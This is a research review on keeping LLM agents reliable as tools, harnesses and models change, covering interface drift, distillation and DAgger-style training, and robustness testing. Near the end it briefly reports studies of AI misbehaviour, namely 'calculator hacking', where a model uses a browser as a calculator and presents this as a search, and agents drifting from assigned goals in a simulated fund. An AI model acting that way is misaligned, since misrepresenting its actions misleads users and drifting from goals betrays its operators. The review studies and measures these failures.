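Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, studied single calls. They use "interface drift" more narrowly, to mean changes to the text that describes a tool but not to what the tool does. They added outdated examples to descriptions, renamed parameters, and added distractor tools with overlapping descriptions. These changes are artificial, but nine of the 11 real Notion and Stripe changelog entries they checked closely resembled them.

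The repair layer's validator checks whether a call names an available tool, includes the required fields and has the right structure. If the call fails these checks, the model gets a list of the errors and another chance. When the call names no tool, the layer first asks the model to choose one from the list of available tools.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, repair raised accuracy on the changed interfaces from 71.7% to 81.3% in one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% in another. Asking again without the feedback raised it to only 72.7% and 61.0%, so most of the improvement came from the errors reported in the feedback.

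Among tasks the model had previously got right, the validator flagged 20 of the 22 failures the changes caused in the first benchmark and all 45 in the second. This is encouraging for renamed fields and missing arguments, but the study deliberately excluded changes to what a tool does. A validator would accept a refund of 64 in the right field, whether the tool treated it as pounds or pence. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which checks calls against an approved description, acknowledges the same gap. If a tool starts writing records but keeps its schema and its "read-only" label, the call will still pass.

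As in MCPEvol-Bench, extra tools hurt performance the most. When each change was tested separately on the first benchmark, adding a distractor tool lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 1.3 for outdated examples and 0.7 for renamed parameters. A shop that adds a "store credit" tool next to its refund tool should therefore retest the agent even if the refund tool hasn't changed. Stronger models may be less affected. On the second benchmark, GPT-4o-mini fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

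### Repairs that pass the check but are wrong

When a software update breaks a procedure, a developer may ask a model to rewrite the code. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such repairs on 73 tasks based on real updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite. Some updates removed a function, so the old code stopped with an error. Others changed the code's results without causing an error. For example, Python's function for adding up numbers became more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those already stored in a ledger.

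In the main experiment, models built each repair from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and count how many wrong ones would pass a given check. A check that used only typical inputs passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen by reading the release note for the update, cut that share to 6.5% without rejecting more correct repairs.

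| Kind of update | Wrong repairs passing with typical inputs | With one input from the release note |
|---|---|---|
| Raises an error | 30% | 5% |
| Silent | 57% | 8% |

These percentages cover all the wrong repairs available to the models, most of which a good model wouldn't choose. In 456 attempts each, GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, made 22 wrong repairs that passed the typical-input check, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B made 98. With the extra input, only 7 and 24 passed.

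The extra input helped less when GPT-5.6-luna wrote whole programs. Of its wrong programs that ran cleanly on the typical input, 71% passed the basic check and 48% passed the stricter one. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, the stricter check cut the share that passed from 52% to 11%. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so the comparison is tentative, but a stronger model's rarer mistakes may be harder to catch.

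A wrong repair to the shop's payment code would affect every later refund. The method also depends on a release note that mentions the change. GPT-5.6-luna could write useful test inputs from the note without seeing the code, but neither it nor a person could do so for an unannounced change.

### A tool replaced while a call is waiting

A tool call based on accurate documentation can still have the wrong effect if the tool changes before the call runs. Kim and Kang found an example in two versions of GitHub's MCP server. Both accept a request to create a repository with only a name specified, but version 1.4 makes the repository private by default, while version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read version 1.4's schema can reasonably leave out the privacy setting to create a private repository. If the operator goes back to version 1.3 before the call runs, the same request becomes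 one for a public repository.

A tool can change after an agent writes a call but before the call runs. This can happen when the call waits for a person's approval, when a connection drops and resumes, or when old and new versions run side by side during an update. Kim and Kang had a hosted model, GPT-5.6-sol, write calls to a test tool, then changed the tool's default while the calls awaited permission. All 12 calls ran with the new default, even though the server had announced that its tool list had changed.

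Sometimes a tool's behavior changes but the text an agent reads about it does not. Two versions of DBHub, a database tool, had the same relevant description and schema, but the older one let a particular command alter the database in read-only mode, while the newer one blocked it.

Kim and Kang propose recording which version of the tool the model had read about and sending the call to that version. If that version has since been retired, a replacement may take the call only if the record already names it and an analysis of the replacement's code shows that this particular call would stay within what was approved. In a test with six waiting calls, this method completed the three that remained private and blocked the three that would have become public. Requiring the original version blocked all six, while approving the whole new release let all six through.

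The experiments, which used local recorders in place of real repositories, show that the failure can happen but don't measure how often it does. The risk is probably small for a call that runs immediately, but it grows when an agent works overnight and leaves payments for a manager to approve in the morning. In some cases, stating the setting explicitly is a simple protection. Calls that specified a private repository produced one under both versions.

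### How far agents can adapt

Ordinary software breaks when someone renames a parameter, but an agent can read the new documentation and keep working. The evidence supports this for changes that the agent can see. In Kraishan's tests, agents treated over 90% of explicit errors as problems, and Claude Opus 4.6's performance dropped only slightly in MCPEvol-Bench. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a memory module, its grade on the most heavily changed servers rose from 6.24 to 6.71. They didn't report the same comparison on the original servers, so the module may simply help with tasks in general.

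Documentation helps models use changed functions, but models don't always follow it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, asked 11 models to write code using 270 recently changed functions from Python libraries. When the models had only a short description of the change, 42.6% of their examples ran. With full documentation, 66.4% did, and asking the models to reason or check their work raised this by about 11 points. Most of these models were small and are now old, and they wrote code without running it. A current agent that can run its code and read the errors would probably do better.

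A long-running agent may also be working from old information. If the shop changes a tool during a session, the agent's history still contains perhaps 20 successful calls in the old form, along with the original description unless the harness replaces it. Procedures that an agent saves for later sessions can also become outdated. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds of change that can cause this, including a new web address, a different login method and an updated software library. Du (2026) warns in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that outdated memories can be worse than none.

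Some systems update their own tool documentation. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a system that collects error messages after each batch of tasks, has a model add a sentence or two to the documentation of each affected function, and passes the additions to later runs. This should work well for a renamed parameter. But a tool that silently switches from pounds to pence produces no error message, so the system would have nothing to collect. It therefore adapts least well to silent changes, which are the most likely to carry a mistake through a long run.

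### Updates to the harness and the model

The agent's own software changes too. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five programming harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Some updates install automatically. The researchers ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every code change to which the researchers traced a decline in quality had passed the project's automated checks.

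Differences between harnesses can be hard to tell apart from luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses on hard programming tasks with seven models. Switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share that changed when the same harness was run again, and no harness led consistently.

However, Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found that changing the harness had a large effect when the context window was very small. With the same model, a version that kept the full conversation solved 43 of 169 tasks, while one that shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent got stuck solved 72. Because long runs fill the window, a change in how a harness manages history could matter little in a short test and a lot in deployment. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that quality most often declined after changes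 to context management or to the code that communicates with the model.

Developers may not know when a model has changed, because a provider can release a new version under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, while the model's name stayed the same. A model with a date in its name may also change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on how GPT-4o, acting as a judge, influenced an agent that adapts to its feedback. The effect was strong in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight runs in June, under the same dated name. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, although a fault in the test could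 also produce exactly zero every time.

Announced upgrades can also cause failures. In a small manual comparison of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A person would notice either problem at once, but a harness that expects a fixed format might reject the output, or read the wrong field and pass the value to the next step.

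## Training agents on the states they themselves reach

Developers can reduce covariate shift by training an agent in the states that its own actions lead to. Four common ways of training a student model differ in whose states it sees and in what it learns from them:

| Method | Whose states the student trains on | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert runs (behaviour cloning) | The expert's | The expert's action at every step |
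| DAgger-style mixing | A mixture of the student's and the expert's | The expert's action at every step |
| On-policy distillation | The student's | The teacher's probability for every token the student wrote |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | The student's | Usually one score for the whole run |

Li and colleagues express all four as a single rule, which is to adjust the policy π so as to raise the average of

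w(s, a) × log π(a | s)

In cloning and DAgger-style mixing, a is the expert's action and w is 1, so the student learns to copy the expert. In the other two methods, a is the student's own action. Reinforcement learning sets w by how much better the run turned out than expected. On-policy distillation sets w to log πₑ(a | s) − log π(a | s), where πₑ is the teacher. If the student had a 2% chance of typing the wrong digits at step 12 of the refund and the teacher had a 0.01% chance, w would be about −5.3, and training would make that mistake less likely.

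### Letting an expert finish the student's run

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues had a student model start a programming task and an expert model take over at a random turn between 0 and 30. Software rewrote the earlier turns in the expert's usual format, with no indication that another model had written them. They kept a run only if the final code passed the project's tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix.

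Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* gives two reasons for not using DAgger itself. In DAgger, the expert supplies one action in each state, and a project's tests can't grade a single action. Querying the expert at every step also takes more compute, because it has to process the history again each time.

The researchers also measured how far cloned students drift from their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used ten programming problems, with 50 runs for each model. At every turn, an embedding model converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar histories getting similar lists. They then fitted one normal distribution to the student's lists and another to the expert's, and calculated the Fréchet distance d between them:

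d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two distributions, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Students with 7 and 32 billion parameters drifted by similar amounts. The distance between different samples of the expert's own runs stayed low, so the rise can't have come from the expert's runs growing more varied over time.

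This is direct evidence of covariate shift in cloned agents, but it doesn't show how much harm the shift does. The distance counts every difference in the text, including a different but equally good way of finding a bug. The distance is also a rough estimate, because the researchers fitted each distribution to only ten runs at a time.

The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter student scored on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, after further training. A corrected run is one that the student started and the expert finished.

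| Further training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| The 40.0% recipe without the filter for repetitive runs | 36.4% |
| The 40.0% recipe, training on the student's turns as well | 31.8% |

Replacing about a third of the expert runs with corrected ones helped the student resolve 20 more issues out of 500, a useful gain, though chance could account for some of it. The student also did slightly better when the expert took over at turns 16 to 30 than at turns 0 to 6, resolving 32.6% of issues rather than 31.0%, a difference of only eight issues.

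The last two rows of the table show that training the student on its own states is not enough if it also copies its own actions there. The filter removed runs that repeated the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. These runs made up under 4% of the total and had all passed the tests, but keeping them lowered the score by 3.6 points. Training only on the student's own successful runs made the 32-billion-parameter model much worse. Reinforcement learning is partly protected against this because it also makes actions from failed runs less likely.

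### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li and colleagues chose between the student and the teacher afresh at every turn. In training round i, the teacher acts with probability

βᵢ = max(0.6, 1 − 0.2(i − 1))

and otherwise the student does. In either case, the program records what the teacher would have done, and the student trains on those answers. Each of the five rounds covers 512 programming tasks, and the program discards runs that don't end with a valid code change. The student learns from each round's new runs, whereas the original DAgger retrains on all the data so far, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

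A second version resembles expert corrections. The student takes up to the first 40 turns and the teacher takes the rest. The student also trains on what the teacher would have done during the student's turns.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B. Li and colleagues tested them on the 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that they could set up:

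| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation, the best of the established methods, by 3.9 points (18 issues) for the smaller student and 3.6 points (17 issues) for the larger. On 100 tasks held back from the training collection, it led by one task for the smaller student and three for the larger.

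The comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning, which used a separate set of 293 tasks while the other methods drew on 2,338. The algorithm also learns by comparing eight attempts at the same task, so it gets no signal when all eight fail, as often happens with a weak student.

Some of the improvement over the untrained model probably comes from learning to finish tasks. The 4B model submitted a code change for 52% of issues before training and for 98% after fine-tuning on the teacher's runs. Of the submitted changes, about 21% were correct before fine-tuning and 23% after. With turn-by-turn mixing, 28% were correct, so that method seems to have improved the quality of the work as well. The untrained model may have finished mainly the easier tasks, in which case these figures understate how much both methods improved quality.

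Li and colleagues also measured covariate shift, in a different way from Lauffer and colleagues. They ran each 4B student on 100 tasks and compared its token probabilities with the teacher's in the states it reached, using the reverse KL divergence:

KL = Σₐ π(a | s) log(π(a | s) / πₑ(a | s))

The divergence is 0 if the student and teacher give every token the same probability. Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs lowered the average divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10 at first, but it rose to about 0.126 with more training. With turn-by-turn mixing, it stayed near 0.10.

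This measure is closer than the Fréchet distance to what DAgger's guarantee depends on, the student's error rate in its own states. But a student that agrees with the teacher can still be wrong. The rise in divergence after longer fine-tuning is consistent with covariate shift, though overfitting to a small set of runs might also cause it. Measuring the divergence in the teacher's states as well would help separate the two explanations.

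The mixed runs also differ from real use, where the student takes every turn. Because the teacher's share never falls below 60%, the chance that the student takes any given five turns in a row is at most 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The training data therefore contain few long stretches in which the student builds on its own mistakes. The version in which the student takes all the early turns has more of these stretches but gave smaller gains, possibly because it left the teacher with worse situations to repair.

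### When the teacher is lost too

A teacher model helps only if it chooses good actions in the states the student reaches. After the refund agent has typed the wrong number, 48231, a teacher given the history at step 13 may well look up 48231 too. On-policy distillation would then reward the student for continuing the mistake.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems by having a teacher model continue a smaller student model's solutions from various points. When the student's solution was correct, the teacher reached the right answer at least 93% of the time from every point. On problems that the teacher could usually solve but the student had got wrong, the teacher's success rate fell from 82% when it took over at the start of the student's solution to 29% when it took over near the end. By then, half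 of the teacher's failures gave the same wrong answer as the student. About a third of the training tokens came at points from which the teacher rarely recovered.

The teacher could still criticise work that it failed to continue correctly. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, regardless of how likely it was to recover from them. When the student rewrote its wrong solutions using this criticism, its average score after training was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation. But the criticism included the correct final answer, which a developer has for a mathematics exercise but often lacks for an agent's task.

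Longer runs make the problem worse. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation on mathematics improved as the limit on the student's text rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a more severe failure in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks. Success fell to nearly zero for students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and for larger students the gap between student and teacher grew with each turn. Training on only the first few turns and gradually adding more prevented the collapse. So did having the teacher play the opening turns and gradually handing them over to the student.

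A strong expert can often rescue a run. On Lauffer and colleagues' main set of training problems, 62% of runs succeeded when Claude 3.7 Sonnet could take over, compared with 36% when the student worked alone. Some runs may have failed because Claude couldn't repair the student's earlier work, though Claude would also fail some problems from scratch. The researchers discarded failed runs, so the student never trained on the states that were hardest to recover from.

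Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, separated two parts of what a teacher has to continue: the history before the current action, and the part of that action already written. Either can come from the student or the teacher. They trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in four environments, including an online shop and a set of office tasks. These are the success rates for Qwen3-8B in the shop:

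| History written by | Start of the current action written by | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 58.9% |

Training on the student's history and the teacher's action, as DAgger does, worked best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and environment. Taking both from the student, as on-policy distillation does, worked worst in all 12. The teacher's continuations were appropriate 80% of the time when it could write the whole action, but only 56% of the time when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command. Much of the difficulty therefore came from having to finish a bad action rather than from reading a bad history.

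The researchers also tested recovery directly by restarting trained students from the same faulty histories. Those trained on student histories and teacher actions corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. More than 80% of the student histories in the training data contained an uncorrected error, compared with fewer than 20% of the teacher histories, so students trained on them had seen many more repairs.

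Gao and colleagues prepared their teacher unusually well. It was the same model as the student, with added written guidance based partly on the student's failures. The tasks were also short, with limits of 15 to 32 actions. Even so, adding some data written entirely by the student improved the results, especially late in training, when the student made fewer mistakes. On-policy distillation may therefore work better once the student is fairly competent.

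### Small students and frontier models

The programming agents in these studies had 4 to 32 billion parameters, resolved at most 40% of issues, and learned from stronger models. A company training the best model available has no stronger one to copy. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using human experts, hints, or the best of several attempts by the same model instead, and Gao and colleagues' results show that hints can work.

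On-policy distillation is already part of larger training programmes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, and combining them through on-policy distillation. Distillation is used there to merge skills, so the example doesn't show how much it reduces compounding errors.

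The small-model results are harder to apply to frontier agents because those agents are also trained with reinforcement learning. According to Barber and Denain of the research group Epoch AI, practice environments have become central to how frontier companies train their models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that training the company's programming model after pretraining used more computing power than pretraining itself. So much practice already covers many of the states that follow a model's mistakes, so expert corrections would probably help frontier agents by less than the 4 points they gained over cloning with the small models.

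A single score per run gives an agent little guidance and is sometimes wrong, so more detailed feedback might help. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming agent from the KwaiKAT team, describes an audit in which about 16% of early practice runs contained a fault in the test environment. In the worst cases, one fault left the next 40 or so steps with empty tool outputs. Another group of bugs gave wrong verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples before the team fixed its software. The team also began giving failed runs partial credit for finding the right files or passing some of the tests.

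### Changes that come after training

Training an agent on its own runs prepares it for the states it reaches in the training environment. Suppose a shop trains its refund agent in March on a copy of its systems, with a clerk taking over at random moments. The data would include the agent's mistyped order numbers and false spreadsheet rows, and the clerk's corrections. It wouldn't include an order page that the shop introduces in June, however many runs the agent completes in March.

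Training in one environment can even make an agent dependent on it. The KwaiKAT team found that reinforcement learning with a single harness taught models that harness's conventions as well as the task. When the tool-call format changed, the software failed much more often to parse the models' calls. Models also came to depend on how the harness arranged the history and on when it prompted them to reflect or stop.

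The team therefore trained with several harnesses and varied tool names, argument conventions and output formats while keeping the tools' functions the same. It also exposed the model to missing software, temporary command failures and cut-off outputs to give it practice in continuing after a fault. Ishmam and Marino apply the same idea to web pages by training on several versions of a website. The team's main benchmark results all use the Claude Code harness, which was also used in training, so they don't show how well the model works with an unfamiliar harness.

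Such variation can prepare an agent only for the kinds of change that developers think to include, such as a renamed parameter. It wouldn't prepare the refund agent for a payment tool that switches from pounds to pence, because the team's variations don't change what each tool does. Practice in recovering from its own mistakes may also help an agent recover from mistakes that a redesign causes, but Gao and colleagues tested recovery only in the training environments.

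The shop could keep training the agent after each change, using runs on its current systems. Someone would first have to notice the change, and by then the agent would already have processed real refunds. The scoring would also have to detect the new mistake. If it checks only that a refund has the status "processed", a payment of 64p counts as a success, and further reinforcement learning would make the agent more likely to repeat the mistake.

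## Testing for the missing states and judging what a pass shows

Running 300 single refunds from start to finish would probably miss a state that comes up once in a thousand refunds, and would certainly miss states that arise only late in a long session. Testers can look for such states on purpose, but each method reaches only some of them.

### Longer sessions and repeated runs

If the agent will process 40 refunds per session, some test sessions should also contain 40 refunds. They should start with the spreadsheet that an earlier session left behind and continue past the point where the harness compacts the history. These sessions reach late states about as often as real use does, but 300 of them take 720,000 steps, compared with 18,000 for 300 single refunds.

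A single pass or fail also gives little information about 2,400 steps. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly grade the steps as well. They warn that if developers train an agent on the same signs of progress that the test measures, a mistaken idea of progress will affect both the agent and the test.

Repeating each task under several conditions shows how much the results vary. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives two ways to summarise N tasks under M conditions, where sᵢₘ is 1 if the agent completes task i under condition m and 0 otherwise:

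average success = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ sᵢₘ

worst-case success = (1/N) Σᵢ minₘ sᵢₘ

An agent that completes every refund under 11 conditions and fails every refund under the twelfth has an average score of 92%. Its worst-case score, the share of refunds it completes under all 12 conditions, is zero. The worst-case score reveals a condition that always defeats the agent, but random failures also lower it. An agent that fails 5% of runs at random, whatever the condition, completes all 12 versions of a refund only 54% of the time. Several runs under each condition would tell the two agents apart, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found very little repeated or long-term testing, and no benchmark with robustness as its main subject.

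### Starting from a damaged state

Testers can also put the agent directly into a rare state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes such a test for agents that operate a computer. Software replays a recorded run up to a chosen step, and a second policy then takes wrong actions. The agent has recovered if it gets back to a point from which the rest of the original run completes the user's request.

The shop could start its agent at step 17 of the kettle refund, with 48231 in the spreadsheet and the stranger's order already marked. Suppose the agent fails to repair the damage in 20 of 50 attempts. The share of all refunds that fail this way is then

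P(reaching the state) × P(failing from there)

If one refund in 1,000 reaches that state, the result is 0.001 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. Fifty runs are enough for a rough estimate of the 0.4, which ordinary testing would need tens of thousands of refunds to measure. They don't measure how often refunds reach the state, so that figure has to come from full runs or from records of real use. The method also covers only the damage that testers think of, and a history written by testers or another model may affect the agent differently from one it wrote itself.

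### AgentPerturb

Another approach is to change something the agent reads while keeping its goal the same. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes one of four things: the user's request, the written procedure for the job, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. Each change removes needed information, adds irrelevant material or introduces an error, which makes 12 kinds of perturbation. For the refund agent, one would be a customer's message without an order number, and another would be an obsolete returns policy next to the current one.

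A language model wrote the changes. A second model checked that only the intended part had changed, that the goal was the same and that the agent could still complete the task. When a change removed essential information, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon is the collection of office and software tasks that Lee used to study drift. Every model attempted each task once unchanged and once with each kind of perturbation, always in the Codex harness. These are the scores out of 100 for six of the models and the average for all ten:

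| Model | APEX-Agents, unchanged | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, unchanged | Toolathlon, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
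| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Every model scored lower on both benchmarks when something had changed, losing an average of 21.8% of the original score on one and 26.4% on the other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the unchanged APEX-Agents tasks but lost almost half of it when something changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started four points lower but lost less than four points, so a company that chose between them by their scores on the unchanged tasks would have picked the model that was more affected by change.

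The three models that ranked highest on a general capability index lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with only ten models the relationship wasn't statistically significant. A model's rank on one benchmark was also almost unrelated to its rank on the other, so robustness at one kind of work was a poor guide to robustness at the other.

Some differences between a perturbed run and its unchanged partner may be due to chance, but Xu and colleagues attribute them all to the perturbation. Models' choices are partly random, and in Lee's data 23% of model-task combinations on unchanged Toolathlon tasks had both successes and failures. One unchanged run per task is therefore too few to measure a single model's loss precisely. GLM-5.2's 56% loss on Toolathlon, the largest in Xu's study, is calculated from a baseline of only four successes. The average losses are more reliable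 because they use about 250 unchanged and 3,000 perturbed runs per benchmark.

The most harmful kind of perturbation depended on the tasks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage. On APEX-Agents, several kinds did about equal damage, though errors in the procedure were slightly more harmful than the rest.

One APEX-Agents task was to calculate how much value an acquisition would add for the buyer. The right method is to subtract the target's valuation multiple from the buyer's and multiply the difference by the target's earnings, so the answer in millions of dollars is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6. The perturbation deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from earlier conversation, though the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0,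 and reported the purchase price as the value created.

Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after completing the unchanged version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into later work. Other researchers similarly found that agents ignored evidence in failed runs. Xu and colleagues' reading can't show how often doubt leads to a recovery, because it covered only failures.

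Perturbations also made a few runs much longer. For Hunyuan-3-High, the mean number of tokens used in successful runs rose by 73%, while the median hardly changed. The increase came from a few runs that went in loops, and a test that counts only successes would miss it.

The study used one harness and made one change at a time, before the run began. In deployment, an agent may meet a redesigned page and an outdated memory on the same day. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that an agent's success under combined tool perturbations couldn't be inferred from its success under the more harmful one alone. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts perturbations by the part of the agent's decision process they affect, but each of its 199 test tasks takes a single turn, so an early error can't compound over later turns.

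### Replaying real work

Tests built from real work don't depend on guesses about what customers will request. The simplest kind gives a new model the tool outputs recorded during an old run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay and proposes using it to check, without touching live systems, whether the new model reaches the same conclusions as its predecessor.

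A mock replay, like a recorded-step test, follows the recording even where the new agent would have acted differently. If the old refund agent opened the order page at step 5 and the new one would look up the payment first, every later step builds on a history that the new agent would never have produced.

To measure how soon this happens, Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, stopped programming runs after 30% or 70% of their steps, rebuilt the environment as it was at that point, and had either another model or the same model finish the job. The table shows how far the continuing model got before it first chose a different command from the one in the recorded run, as a share of the recorded run's remaining steps.

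| Model that finished the run | Starting 30% of the way through | Starting 70% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model replacing the weaker | 3% | 34% |
| Weaker model continuing its own run | 27% | 63% |
| Weaker model replacing the stronger | 8% | 39% |
| Stronger model continuing its own run | 74% | 86% |

After an early change of model, a replay would therefore test 92% to 97% of the remaining steps in the wrong state. The measure counts any difference in the text of a command, so some of those states would have been equivalent in practice. Both models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks when working alone. Forecasts based on logged runs missed all three successes that followed a change of model and predicted two that never happened, but five cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

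In principle, statisticians can correct for the mismatch by weighting each recorded run by how much likelier the new agent is to produce it than the old one:

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

The correction breaks down in long runs. If the new agent is half as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a 50-step run gets a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵, and the recordings contain almost no usable information about the new agent.

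A better use of a recording is to rebuild its starting point and let the new agent work freely from there. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) did this with 129 programming tasks selected from 20,000 real sessions. Software agents reconstructed the user's files and programs as they were before the session, then reran the original tool calls to check that the results matched the recording. The match averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method suits programming, where most of the environment is files, but a test set in a shop would also have to recreate the payment provider and the customer.

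*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a model that simulates the environment, learning its behavior from recorded runs and tracking what the new agent has changed. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a simpler method for testing customer-service agents, in which every tool that stores or changes anything is replaced with a stand-in that returns invented responses. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes and exposed faulty tool calls before they could affect customers. The method did not test the real back end, including its delays, stored records and side effects, where the false spreadsheet row and the misdirected refund would appear.

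Before it releases a model, OpenAI takes real conversations that users had with an older model and has the candidate model write a new reply at some point in each one (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Graders count various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the company checks these forecasts by repeating the count on real traffic after release. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

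*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

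For agents, the environment is even harder to reproduce. OpenAI used 120,000 runs by its employees' coding agents to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, and had a language model imitate the tools. When the imitating model could consult the original run, the code and a database of earlier tool responses, another model could barely distinguish the simulated runs from real ones. This is the most realistic of these tests, but it starts from histories that an older agent produced, and the new agent may produce different ones. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and it acknowledges that outside evaluators generally have no access to data from such runs.

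### Whether agents keep to their goals and rules

An agent can complete its task and still break a rule on the way, or gradually begin to serve a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agent's final goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a set size. The researchers then measured whether it switched back to the emissions goal.

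All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested new money correctly in all 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens, and only occasionally failed to sell its old holdings. Every model failed to sell old holdings more often than it invested new money incorrectly.

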